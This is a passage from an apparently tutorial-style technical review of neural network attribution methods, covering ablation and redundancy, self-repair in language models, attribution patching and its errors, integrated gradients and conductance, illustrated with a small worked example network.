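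Redundancy also appeared among harmful effects. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points, and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45. Removing both raised it by 5.16, which is 1.57 more than the sum, so the interaction for this target is +1.57. Like p and q above, the two units partly duplicate each other in lowering the target.

These results show that redundancy exists in an ordinary trained network, but not how common it is, because Meyes and colleagues describe only a few of the 190 pairs in detail. How much a unit's incoming weights changed during training could help separate redundant units from idle ones. In their network, removing unit 6 caused a drop of only 1.4 points, and removing unit 11, 13 or 18 had a similarly small effect. The incoming weights of all four had barely changed from their random starting values, whereas those of units with large removal effects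 had usually changed a lot. So if a unit's weights have clearly changed but removing it alone causes no drop, it is worth testing again with other units removed alongside it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag worked out why neuron 0 in their game-playing network seemed unimportant although its connection to itself was vital. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. For every single lesion they ran 512 trials of 16 games each. The 51 connections alone have more than two quadrillion possible combinations, so they sampled about 70,000.

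Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes neuron 0 overpower the other outputs, so the player stands still under fire. If the connection from −4 is also cut, nothing excites neuron 0, and play recovers.

| Self-connection | Connection from −4 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal |
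| Intact | Cut | Normal |
| Cut | Intact | Mostly "no action", low score |
| Cut | Cut | Normal again |

Silencing the whole neuron cuts both connections, which explains why it does so little damage. The self-connection is like the hiker's ducking, since the network needs it only because of the input from −4. Neuroscientists call it the Sprague effect when a second lesion undoes the damage of a first, and they first described it in cats.

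If N is the normal score and L the low one, the interaction between the two connections is N − N − L + N = N − L. The interaction between c and d is also positive, but removing d after c has no effect, whereas cutting the second connection after the first restores the score to N. Because the interaction score alone cannot distinguish these cases, a study should report all four scores used to calculate it.

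Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed them most also tended to lower the score most. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the single-lesion ranking, because both measurements come from networks with one part missing, and neither can show what happens when two parts are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag ranked neuron 0 first when they instead averaged over combinations of lesions.

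They call the single-lesion results biased, which is fair if the scores are supposed to measure how much each neuron contributes to the play. But neuron 0's near-zero score is correct as a prediction of what happens when someone silences that neuron alone.

### Self-repair in language models

In a deep network, later layers can respond to the ablation of an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

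Ablating a layer should reduce the output by at least the layer's direct contribution, because it can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller than the direct contribution. The reduction and the direct contribution also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer and remeasured the direct contributions of all the others. Ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It is a case of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed part. In this model, the compensation is incomplete on average.

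They found that the MLP layers also contribute to the small falls. Several late MLP layers lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, but lower it less after an ablation. Suppose that a unit u adds 1 to an output and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.4. The direct effect of u is 1, but removing u also stops the subtraction, so the output falls only from 0.6 to 0. The total effect is therefore smaller than the direct effect, even though no backup unit has replaced u.

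DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training so that the network learns to work without them, so dropout cannot explain the backups here. McGrath and colleagues left open whether layer 20 only restores the logit or also replaces other information that layer 18 would have passed on.

More recent work has found that layers counteract each other even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to add vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). GPT-2, which many older ablation studies used, and Microsoft's Phi models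 did not show this pattern.

They then rescaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer's output opposed it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing vector, replacing some of it. This effect was strongest in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such extreme settings are off-distribution and that the compensation may be a separate mechanism from the ordinary correction. They measured the direction of the response, not how much of the model's final output it preserved, so their result confirms that compensation occurs in newer models but doesn't show how much it distorts removal effects.

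A removal effect can also be small because the next layer ordinarily corrects what a layer writes. In many of the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, the next layer responded to a small change with an equal and opposite one. Ablating that part of the first layer's output also removes the correction, so little changes in later layers. The small effect then accurately measures the layer's lasting contribution, whereas after self-repair it understates what the layer contributes to the intact model.

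Direct effects exclude both backup and correction by later layers, but they are 0 for units such as c and d. Comparing the total and direct effects can show that later layers responded. To tell whether the response was backup or correction, one must measure those layers before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did.

### What the finished network cannot show about training

A unit can be essential to a trained network even if the task can be learned without it. Training adjusted the other weights with that unit in place, and ablation leaves those weights fixed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that ablating a neuron in a trained network cannot show whether networks need to learn neurons of that kind.

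Their example is class selectivity, which is how much more a neuron responds to some classes of picture than to others. Many researchers had assumed selective neurons were important because they are easy to interpret, and had tested this by ablation, with mixed results. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos had instead added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss, so networks had to learn the task with less of it. Performance was largely unaffected, and some networks improved. Ablating selective neurons could not have shown this, because a drop in accuracy would only prove that a network with one particular set of weights relied on them.

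Meyes and colleagues found similar evidence in VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers. When intact, the network depended heavily on filters that its task evidently did not require. They removed a quarter of the filters in each of the two layers where ablation did the most damage, one layer at a time, and then resumed training with part of the network frozen. After one pass through the training data, the share of pictures with the right class among the network's top five guesses was within 1 percentage point of its original value. They repeated the cycle until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, and after retraining this share was still less than 4 points below its original value.

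Removal effects reliably predict what will happen if someone disables a unit and leaves everything else alone, but they are a poor guide to how small a network could be after retraining.

### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

In a text-predicting network, one neuron's activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this "sentiment neuron" in 2019, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well (reviewed by Leavitt and Morcos). One explanation is that the information was spread over many neurons, and this one was just the easiest to read.

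Leavitt and Morcos propose a test for such cases. A layer's activations form a vector h, and a feature may correspond to a direction v, which is a weighted combination of neurons. To ablate the direction, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it, leaving h − (h · v)v, where v has length 1. If the network relies on the combination more than on any one neuron, ablating the direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

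For example, the split copies of e have activations (0.5, 0.5), and setting either one to zero does not lower the output. The direction that weights both equally is (1, 1)/√2. Removing it turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0, 0), which lowers the output by the full point. Ablating that direction therefore has the same effect as ablating e in the original network.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, ran both kinds of ablation on a language model with 125 million parameters. Some units in its MLP layers compute explicit logical combinations. Each takes two values A and B between 0 and 1 and outputs A·B ("A and B") or A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer separates commas, line breaks and common words such as "the" from words with more content. Its role is easy to read, but ablating it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. (A rise of 1 nat divides the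 probability that the model typically gives the correct next token by about 2.7.)

Removing the corresponding direction from the first layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. The increase was 1.6 times as large at common function words, where this feature should matter most. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, removing the direction raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one, and the increase was 4.2 times as large at the relevant positions. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so no single unit is necessary.

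Whole layers showed some redundancy as well. Ablating the logical units one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that added up to about 3.5 nats, while ablating them in all twelve layers at once raised it by 5.16. Ablating the same number of ordinary units in all layers raised it by 4.63, so most of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

The figure of 148 compares the effect of removing the direction with the effect of removing a random direction, not with the effect of removing the unit. A random direction usually carries little of a layer's activity, so removing it may do almost no damage, and 148 times that damage can still be small. A stricter control would remove directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the tested direction. The extra damage at function words is better evidence that the model uses this particular feature, though the results come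 from one unusual architecture.

If the result holds more widely, single neurons are often the wrong units to remove, and a ranking of neurons by removal effect is weak evidence of which features a network uses. Removing directions instead avoids the problem of duplicates, but it is hard to choose which ones to test, since a layer's output in Oskin's model has 768 dimensions and infinitely many directions. Oskin took the directions from neurons whose behaviour was already readable, so the search for features still began with single neurons.

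## What does the gradient at a unit measure?

Ablation takes one run per unit, which is too many runs when the units are the neurons of a large language model at every position in a long text. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such units in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gradient methods can score all of them with one forward pass and one backward pass.

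The gradient of the target at a unit with activation a is

∂F/∂a = the limit of [F(a + h) − F(a)] / h as h approaches 0,

where the other units in the same layer stay fixed and all later layers respond. It measures the effect of a very small change in the activation, per unit of change. In the five-unit network, raising c from 1 to 1.01 raises F by 0.03, so the gradient at c is 3.

The backward pass computes this number by multiplying the slopes along each route from the output back to the unit, then adding the products. Unit c has one route, through relu(c + d − 1). That neuron is active, so its slope is 1, and it enters F with a weight of 3, so the gradient at c is 3. Unit a has two routes, through relu(a + b) and relu(a + b − 1). Both neurons are active and enter F with weights 1 and −1, so the gradient at a is 0. The gradient at b is 0 for the same reason. Unit e's two routes contribute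 2 and −2, so its gradient is also 0.

The gradient at e is zero, which is correct for small changes because min(2e, 1) stays at 1 until e falls below 0.5. But removing e lowers F by 1, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing the unit.

### Why the raw gradient depends on scale

Suppose we multiply c's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Since relu(10x) = 10·relu(x), the activation of c becomes 10, and the second term of F becomes 3·relu(c/10 + d − 1). The network still computes the same function, but the gradient at c falls from 3 to 0.3, while the gradient at d stays at 3. A ranking by raw gradient would put d far above c, although the two units do the same job.

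Hidden units have no common scale, so comparing their raw gradients is like comparing the price of flour per gram with the price of sugar per kilogram. Saliency maps mostly avoid this problem because all the pixels of an image share one brightness scale.

Multiplying the gradient by the activation cancels the scale, since 0.3 × 10 and 3 × 1 are both 3. The activation alone depends on the scale, because it grows tenfold when the gradient shrinks tenfold. It also doesn't show the direction of the effect. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, even if the neuron lowers the target.

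### Gradient times activation estimates the removal effect

The product can also be derived from the removal effect. Near the actual activation a, a straight line approximates the target, so its value at the reference r is

F(r) ≈ F(a) + F′(a)·(r − a).

Rearranging gives

F(a) − F(r) ≈ F′(a)·(a − r).

The left side is the removal effect. The right side is gradient times activation, or more exactly the gradient times the activation's difference from its reference value. If the unit outputs a vector, as an attention head does, the product is a dot product.

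| Unit | Gradient | Gradient times activation, reference zero | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | 6 | 7 |

The estimate is exact for the first four units and misses e completely. Even where it is exact, it has the same problems as removing one unit at a time.

The same gradients can be used with any reference value. With the means from the earlier example, the score for c is 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and the score for e is 0, and both match the effects of mean ablation. Actual ablation would require new runs for each reference value.

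Dhamdhere and colleagues checked the estimate in an image classifier. For 100 pictures, they took the ten convolutional filters that each method scored highest and ablated them one at a time. The fall in the class score correlated at 0.92 with gradient times activation and at 0.07 with activation alone. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because ablating single filters resembles computing a gradient. The high correlation is good evidence that a linear approximation worked well for ablating single filters in that network, but not that such ablations are the right measure of importance.

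### Attribution patching

In language models, the reference usually comes from a matched prompt. If x is the prompt to explain and x′ is the matched prompt, the estimated removal effect is

(a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂F/∂a, with the gradient taken on x.

Nanda (2023) introduced this estimate in *Attribution Patching* and named it after activation patching, the usual term for overwriting an activation with its value from another prompt. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda reckons that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position in a 100-token prompt would take about 30,000 times as much compute.

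Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt, so the score estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt and estimate the effect of removal. The two can disagree even more than the exact effects do. If all five units of the example start at zero, the slopes for a small increase are 1 for a and b, 0 for c and d, and 2 for e. Multiplying by the full activations gives estimated gains of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 2, whereas the real gains are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The estimate for e was too low when it started from the intact network and is now too high. (Zero is also exactly where relu(a + b) and relu(2e) switch on, so software must choose between the slopes on either side. If it chooses 0, all five units score 0.)

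Nanda recommends using the estimate to make a shortlist and then checking it with real ablations, as do Kramár and colleagues. False positives do little harm because the ablations expose them, but a false negative like e is more serious because it never reaches the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching random subsets of the units that did not make the list. If including a unit in a subset makes little difference to the measured effect, this gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

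### Where the estimate fails in a ReLU network

When one activation changes and the other units in its layer stay fixed, the target of a ReLU network follows a line of straight segments that meet at kinks. If no kink lies between the actual activation and the reference, gradient times activation is exact. If there is one kink, at k, the error has a simple formula. Let m be the slope at the actual activation and n the slope on the reference's side of the kink. Then

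removal effect − estimate = (n − m)·(k − r).

For e, the kink is at 0.5, m is 0 and n is 2, so the estimate is too low by (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1. This is saturation, where the target depends on the unit over part of the range but is flat at the unit's actual activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues use nearly the same example, although they print max(y, 1) where their description requires min(y, 1).

The score can also overstate a unit's effect. Suppose a unit y feeds the output relu(y − 1), and y is 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. The output is ε, so removing y lowers it by ε. But the slope is 1, so the score is 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, the score is about a hundred times too large, because the calculation treats the slope as 1 all the way down to y = 0, when it is 0 below y = 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues print this example with y = 1 − ε, which does not show the error because the ReLU is then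 off, the slope is 0, and the score is correctly 0.

A kink can even reverse the sign of the score. Suppose the target is relu(y − 1) − min(y, 1) and y is 1.5. The target is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it would be 0 if y were 0, so the unit has lowered it. But the slope at 1.5 is +1, so the score is 1 × 1.5 = +1.5.

Inactive neurons cause a further problem if the score uses the ReLU's input instead of its output. Suppose a neuron's input to the ReLU is −0.5 on the prompt to explain and 2 on the matched prompt. The slope of the ReLU at −0.5 is 0, so the estimate is 0 however much the later layers depend on this neuron. If the score uses the ReLU's output, the estimate is (0 − 2) times the slope of the later layers. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason. The choice doesn't change the result of a real ablation, but it makes the function being approximated closer to linear.

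A unit's score can also be misleading when later neurons are inactive. If the backup in the earlier network, with output u + v and u = 1, is weakened slightly to v = relu(0.9 − u), it is inactive and has a slope of 0, so u scores 1. But removing u activates v, so the output falls by only 0.1. Like a direct effect, the score doesn't include what an inactive backup would contribute if u were removed.

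### Saturation and cancellation in transformers

Transformers contain smooth functions, so the slope usually changes gradually. The largest misses that Kramár and colleagues found came from attention. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the positions it can read from to give each of those positions a score. The softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two positions and the first scores 5 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.993. If patching a key changes the difference from 5 to −5, that weight falls to 0.007, a change of almost 1. The slope of the weight at the starting point is 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.0066, so a linear estimate for the 10-point change in the score difference predicts that the weight will change by only about 0.07.

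To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The gradient can also miss a unit whose direct effect and effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and average the absolute scores. This helped most on single prompts. The cancellations depend on the prompt, so averaging the ordinary scores over many prompts already reduces the problem.

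### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The average error on the five units with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects, was 15 to 22% on the indirect object task, 7 to 44% on the task of completing a later year, and 42 to 69% on recalling facts. The reference also differed between tasks, so factual recall is not necessarily harder for the method. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect object task, but in the other two they replaced a word with a random token, which may change the activations more.

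The gradient can rank an important unit too low even when its average error is moderate. In GPT-2 on the indirect object task, one head in layer 4 had the seventh-largest real effect, but the gradient underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. Adding the next term of the Taylor approximation gives

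F(a) − F(r) ≈ F′(a)·(a − r) − ½·F″(a)·(a − r)².

The important curvature is that of the whole path from the unit to the output. For MLP neurons, the path's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). This is consistent with the softmax finding, because Kramár and colleagues saw those errors at queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax, while Zhang and Wang scored whole heads and neurons.

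The extra term requires one more backward pass for each unit the researcher corrects. On the indirect object task, it reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, a single step overcorrected and increased the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

This correction cannot fix the estimate for e, because a ReLU network has no curvature except at its kinks. F″ is 0 at e = 1, so the extra term is 0. The five-unit network doesn't meet the smoothness requirement of Zhang and Wang's derivation, though transformers with smooth activation functions do.

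One can also correct the estimates by measuring some of the errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a few units account for most of the total error (four units for 80% of it in a GPT-2 example), that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign, and that a unit's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same task. Errors that recur with the same sign do not average out, so adding prompts makes the average score more stable without necessarily making it more accurate.

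For a single prompt, they patched a small representative sample of neurons exactly, shifted the estimates for all the other neurons by the sample's median error, and used the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the result was worse than with no shift in eight of nine settings.

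Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on the indirect object task in one model.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Several methods keep the single backward pass but change how it treats certain operations. They derive from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network as credit. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times activation in ReLU networks without biases, so the changed rules matter mainly for the other operations in a transformer.

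Multiplication is one such operation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15. Their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so gradient times activation is 120 × 3 = 360, twice the real effect. The gradient adds the change through the query, with the key held at 15, to the change through the key, with the query held at 12.

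AttnLRP, a 2024 method by Achtibat and colleagues, divides the credit for a product equally between its factors, which gives the correct 180 here. Edin and colleagues use this rule in their method, GIM, but admit that an equal split is too coarse when a unit affects one factor more than the other.

GIM also treats normalisation and softmax differently. Normalisation layers rescale the residual stream, so removing one unit's output enlarges the outputs of the other units. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant, which keeps this compensation out of the score.

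The softmax rule addresses a form of redundancy. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. In general, the gradient at the score of position j is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where s is a position's weight and g is the slope of the target at that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same g, the differences vanish and the gradient is close to 0, just as it is for a and b. During the backward pass, GIM therefore computes the softmax as if the weights were spread more evenly. Positions with different values of g then count for more, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

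This makes GIM an estimate of the effect of joint removal. Two evaluations of it appear to conflict. Edin and colleagues used a benchmark that keeps the highest-scoring connections and replaces all the others together. GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for the same procedure with ordinary gradients (scores can exceed 1). Zhang and Wang compared GIM with the effect of patching one head at a time and found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They attribute the difference to the first evaluation scoring connections and theirs scoring units. The difference between joint and single removal probably matters too, since a score that gives credit to redundant units should differ from the effects of removing them one at a time.

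Relevance patching (RelP) also replaces gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, but aims to approximate ordinary activation patching. *RelP* (2025) compares RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 indirect object prompts in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. RelP was closer to exact patching, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks. Nanda found that ordinary attribution patching was poor for the residual stream but worked reasonably well for smaller activations, such as the outputs of single heads.

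GIM's three changes would not change any score in the five-unit network, because that network has no softmax, normalisation or multiplication of activations. To give e credit, a method has to measure the slope at activations below 0.5, as integrated gradients does by averaging slopes along a path from the reference.

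## Does adding up gradients along a path give a better score?

Integrated gradients averages the slope over a path from the reference values to the actual activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to score inputs such as pixels, but it works the same way for a hidden layer.

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the activations of the layer, and r₁, r₂ and so on their reference values. The straight path between them is r + α(h − r), where α runs from 0 to 1. The score of unit i is

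IGᵢ = (hᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ dα,

with the slope taken at the point r + α(h − r). All units move together, so at α = 0.5 every unit is halfway between its reference value and its actual activation.

In the five-unit network with zero as the reference, unit a has activation 3α at point α, and each of the other units has activation α. The first term is min(4α, 1), which stops growing at α = 0.25. The second is 3·relu(2α − 1), which starts growing at α = 0.5. The third is min(2α, 1), which stops growing at α = 0.5.

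| Unit | Change in activation | Slope along the path | Integral of the slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 until α = 0.25, then 0 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| b | 1 | 1 until α = 0.25, then 0 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| c | 1 | 0 until α = 0.5, then 3 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| d | 1 | 0 until α = 0.5, then 3 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| e | 1 | 2 until α = 0.5, then 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
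| Sum | | | | 5 |

Unit e now gets its full point, a and b share the point that removal effects missed, and c and d share 3 points instead of getting 3 each.

The scores add up to 5 because integrated gradients has the property of completeness: they always sum to the target minus its value at the reference. To prove it, let g(α) be the target at point α of the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂F/∂hᵢ.

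Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(h) − F(r), on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The proof holds despite the kinks in a ReLU network's target, because the target is continuous and we can integrate each straight segment separately. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) also shows that the scores of a ReLU network match those of softplus approximations, which replace each kink with a smooth curve.

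If a layer has only one unit, completeness makes the unit's score equal its removal effect. This corrects the earlier examples where the gradient failed. The unit with the target relu(y − 1) − min(y, 1) and activation 1.5 now scores −0.5 instead of +1.5, and the unit with the weakened backup scores 0.1 instead of 1.

Completeness holds only if the units of a layer move together. If one unit moves while the others keep their actual activations, the same proof shows that its score equals its removal effect, so the five scores would again be 0, 0, 3, 3 and 1. The formula in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* moves only one neuron, but the experiments needed only ten backward passes, which suggests that the code moved many neurons at once.

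Completeness also requires every part of the path to count equally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers multiplying the slope at each point by a weight, and notes that completeness then generally fails unless the weight is 1 wherever the target changes. In the example, a weight of 0 on the first half of the path and 2 on the second half would change the scores to 0, 0, 3, 3 and 0, which sum to 6 and equal gradient times activation.

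### How many steps the sum needs

Software usually cannot compute the integral exactly, so it averages the slopes at n evenly spaced points. With n = 1 and the point at the end of the path, this is gradient times activation. For the five-unit network, using more points brings the scores closer to their exact values.

| Steps | a | b | c | d | e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
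| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.96 | 5.04 |
| Exact | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |

Completeness provides an easy check on the step size. If the scores don't add up to F(h) − F(r), the steps are too coarse. But individual scores can be wrong even when the sum is nearly right, because their errors can cancel. With five steps, c and d are too high by 0.6 in total and the other units are too low by 0.4, so the sum is off by only 0.2.

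According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so the method is many times slower than gradient times activation, though it still scores all the units of a layer at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites this slowness and the imprecision of the estimate as reasons for switching to relevance patching, which needs one backward pass.

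Some networks need very few steps. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) scored neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier and compared the scores with the effects of ablating groups of neurons. Going from 10 steps to 100 changed the average error by less than 0.2%. But a single gradient, multiplied by the difference from the reference, did equally well in that test. Averaging the slopes made no difference there, so the number of steps could hardly matter. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many steps a network with many saturated units like e needs.

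### Moving the input instead of the activations

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves the network's input in a straight line and lets the hidden activations follow. For inputs xᵢ, reference inputs x′ᵢ and a hidden unit y, it is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα.

This takes the integrated gradients of every input and keeps only the part of each slope that passes through y. Computing it directly requires the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation did not scale well.

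Shrikumar and colleagues removed most of this work with a short proof. Each input moves at the constant rate dxᵢ/dα = xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so we can replace the factor in front of the integral by this rate and move the sum inside:

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · [Σᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα] dα.

By the chain rule, the bracket is dy/dα, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes. Therefore

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · (dy/dα) dα.

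This is path integrated gradients, which allows any path, applied to the hidden layer along the curve that the layer's activations trace as the input moves. In practice, a unit's score is the sum, over all steps, of the slope times the change in the unit's activation since the previous step. Completeness still holds because summing ∂F/∂y · dy/dα over the units in a layer gives dF/dα.

The curve can change the scores even if it starts and ends at the same activations as the straight path. Suppose the network has one input x, which moves from 0 to 1, with c = relu(2x − 1) and d = x. Both units go from 0 to 1, but c stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises twice as fast as d. The term 3·relu(c + d − 1) is zero until x = 2/3. Over the last third of the path, it adds 3 × 2 × 1/3 = 2 to c's score and 3 × 1 × 1/3 = 1 to d's. On the straight path in activations, it added 1.5 to each.

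In 2024, Hanna and colleagues introduced a variant that closely resembles conductance but multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. The average slope here is 3 × 1/3 = 1 for both units, and each changes by 1, so they would get 1 point each, leaving 1 of the 3 points unassigned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this a misspecified path integral, reasonable only if the unit changes at a roughly constant rate, and notes that recent benchmarks have used such variants instead of conductance.

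Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, point out that the hidden path need not be monotone, since a unit's activation can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily in one direction. For example, suppose a layer has two units, s and t, and the target is min(s + t, 1). As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, while s stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1. Earlier ReLU neurons can produce both curves, with s = 2·relu(x − 0.5) and t = relu(4x − 8·relu(x − 0.5)).

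The target reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 0.25, when t is 1 and s has not changed, and the target stays at 1 from then on. So t gets a conductance of 1 and s gets 0. But at the actual input t is 0, and only s keeps the target at 1. Ablation gives s a score of 1 and t a score of 0, as does adding up gradients along the straight path in activations. If the target is relu(s + t − 1) instead, conductance gives t a score of −1 and s a score of +1, although raising t can never lower this target.

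These scores are calculated correctly, but conductance credits units for what they do as the input changes from the reference to its actual value. That may be very different from what they do at the actual input, so conductance is a risky guide to which units the network relies on for that input, at least in networks where many units switch on and off along the path.

But conductance has two practical advantages. One series of runs gives scores for every layer, while a straight path in activations needs a separate series for each layer. The curve also passes only through activations that some input produces, whereas a straight line between two sets of activations may pass through combinations that no input could produce. The inputs along the way may still be strange, such as photographs darkened to a tenth of their brightness.

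Leaving the sum over inputs until last also shows which pixels a unit's score came from. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses this to map the contributions of hidden units back onto the input. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide the score further, among all the pathways that run from an input to the output through one neuron in each layer. To score a pathway, they multiply the slopes along it and integrate the product. The scores of all pathways through a neuron add up to its conductance, and the conductances of all neurons in a convolutional filter add up to the filter's score. Scores from different layers should not be added, since each layer's scores already add up to the whole change in the target.

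The finer division can show that a unit with a small conductance has strong positive and negative pathways that nearly cancel. In a digit classifier, Liu and colleagues examined a first-layer neuron that was very active on pictures of the digit 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3. They scored its 16,384 pathways through the next two layers. The positive and negative pathways nearly cancelled, though they were about as strong as those through which the same neuron substantially raised the logit for 9 and lowered the logit for 8.

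### Internal influence and DeepLIFT

Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the slope at a unit along the path but leaves out the change in its activation:

Influence(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα.

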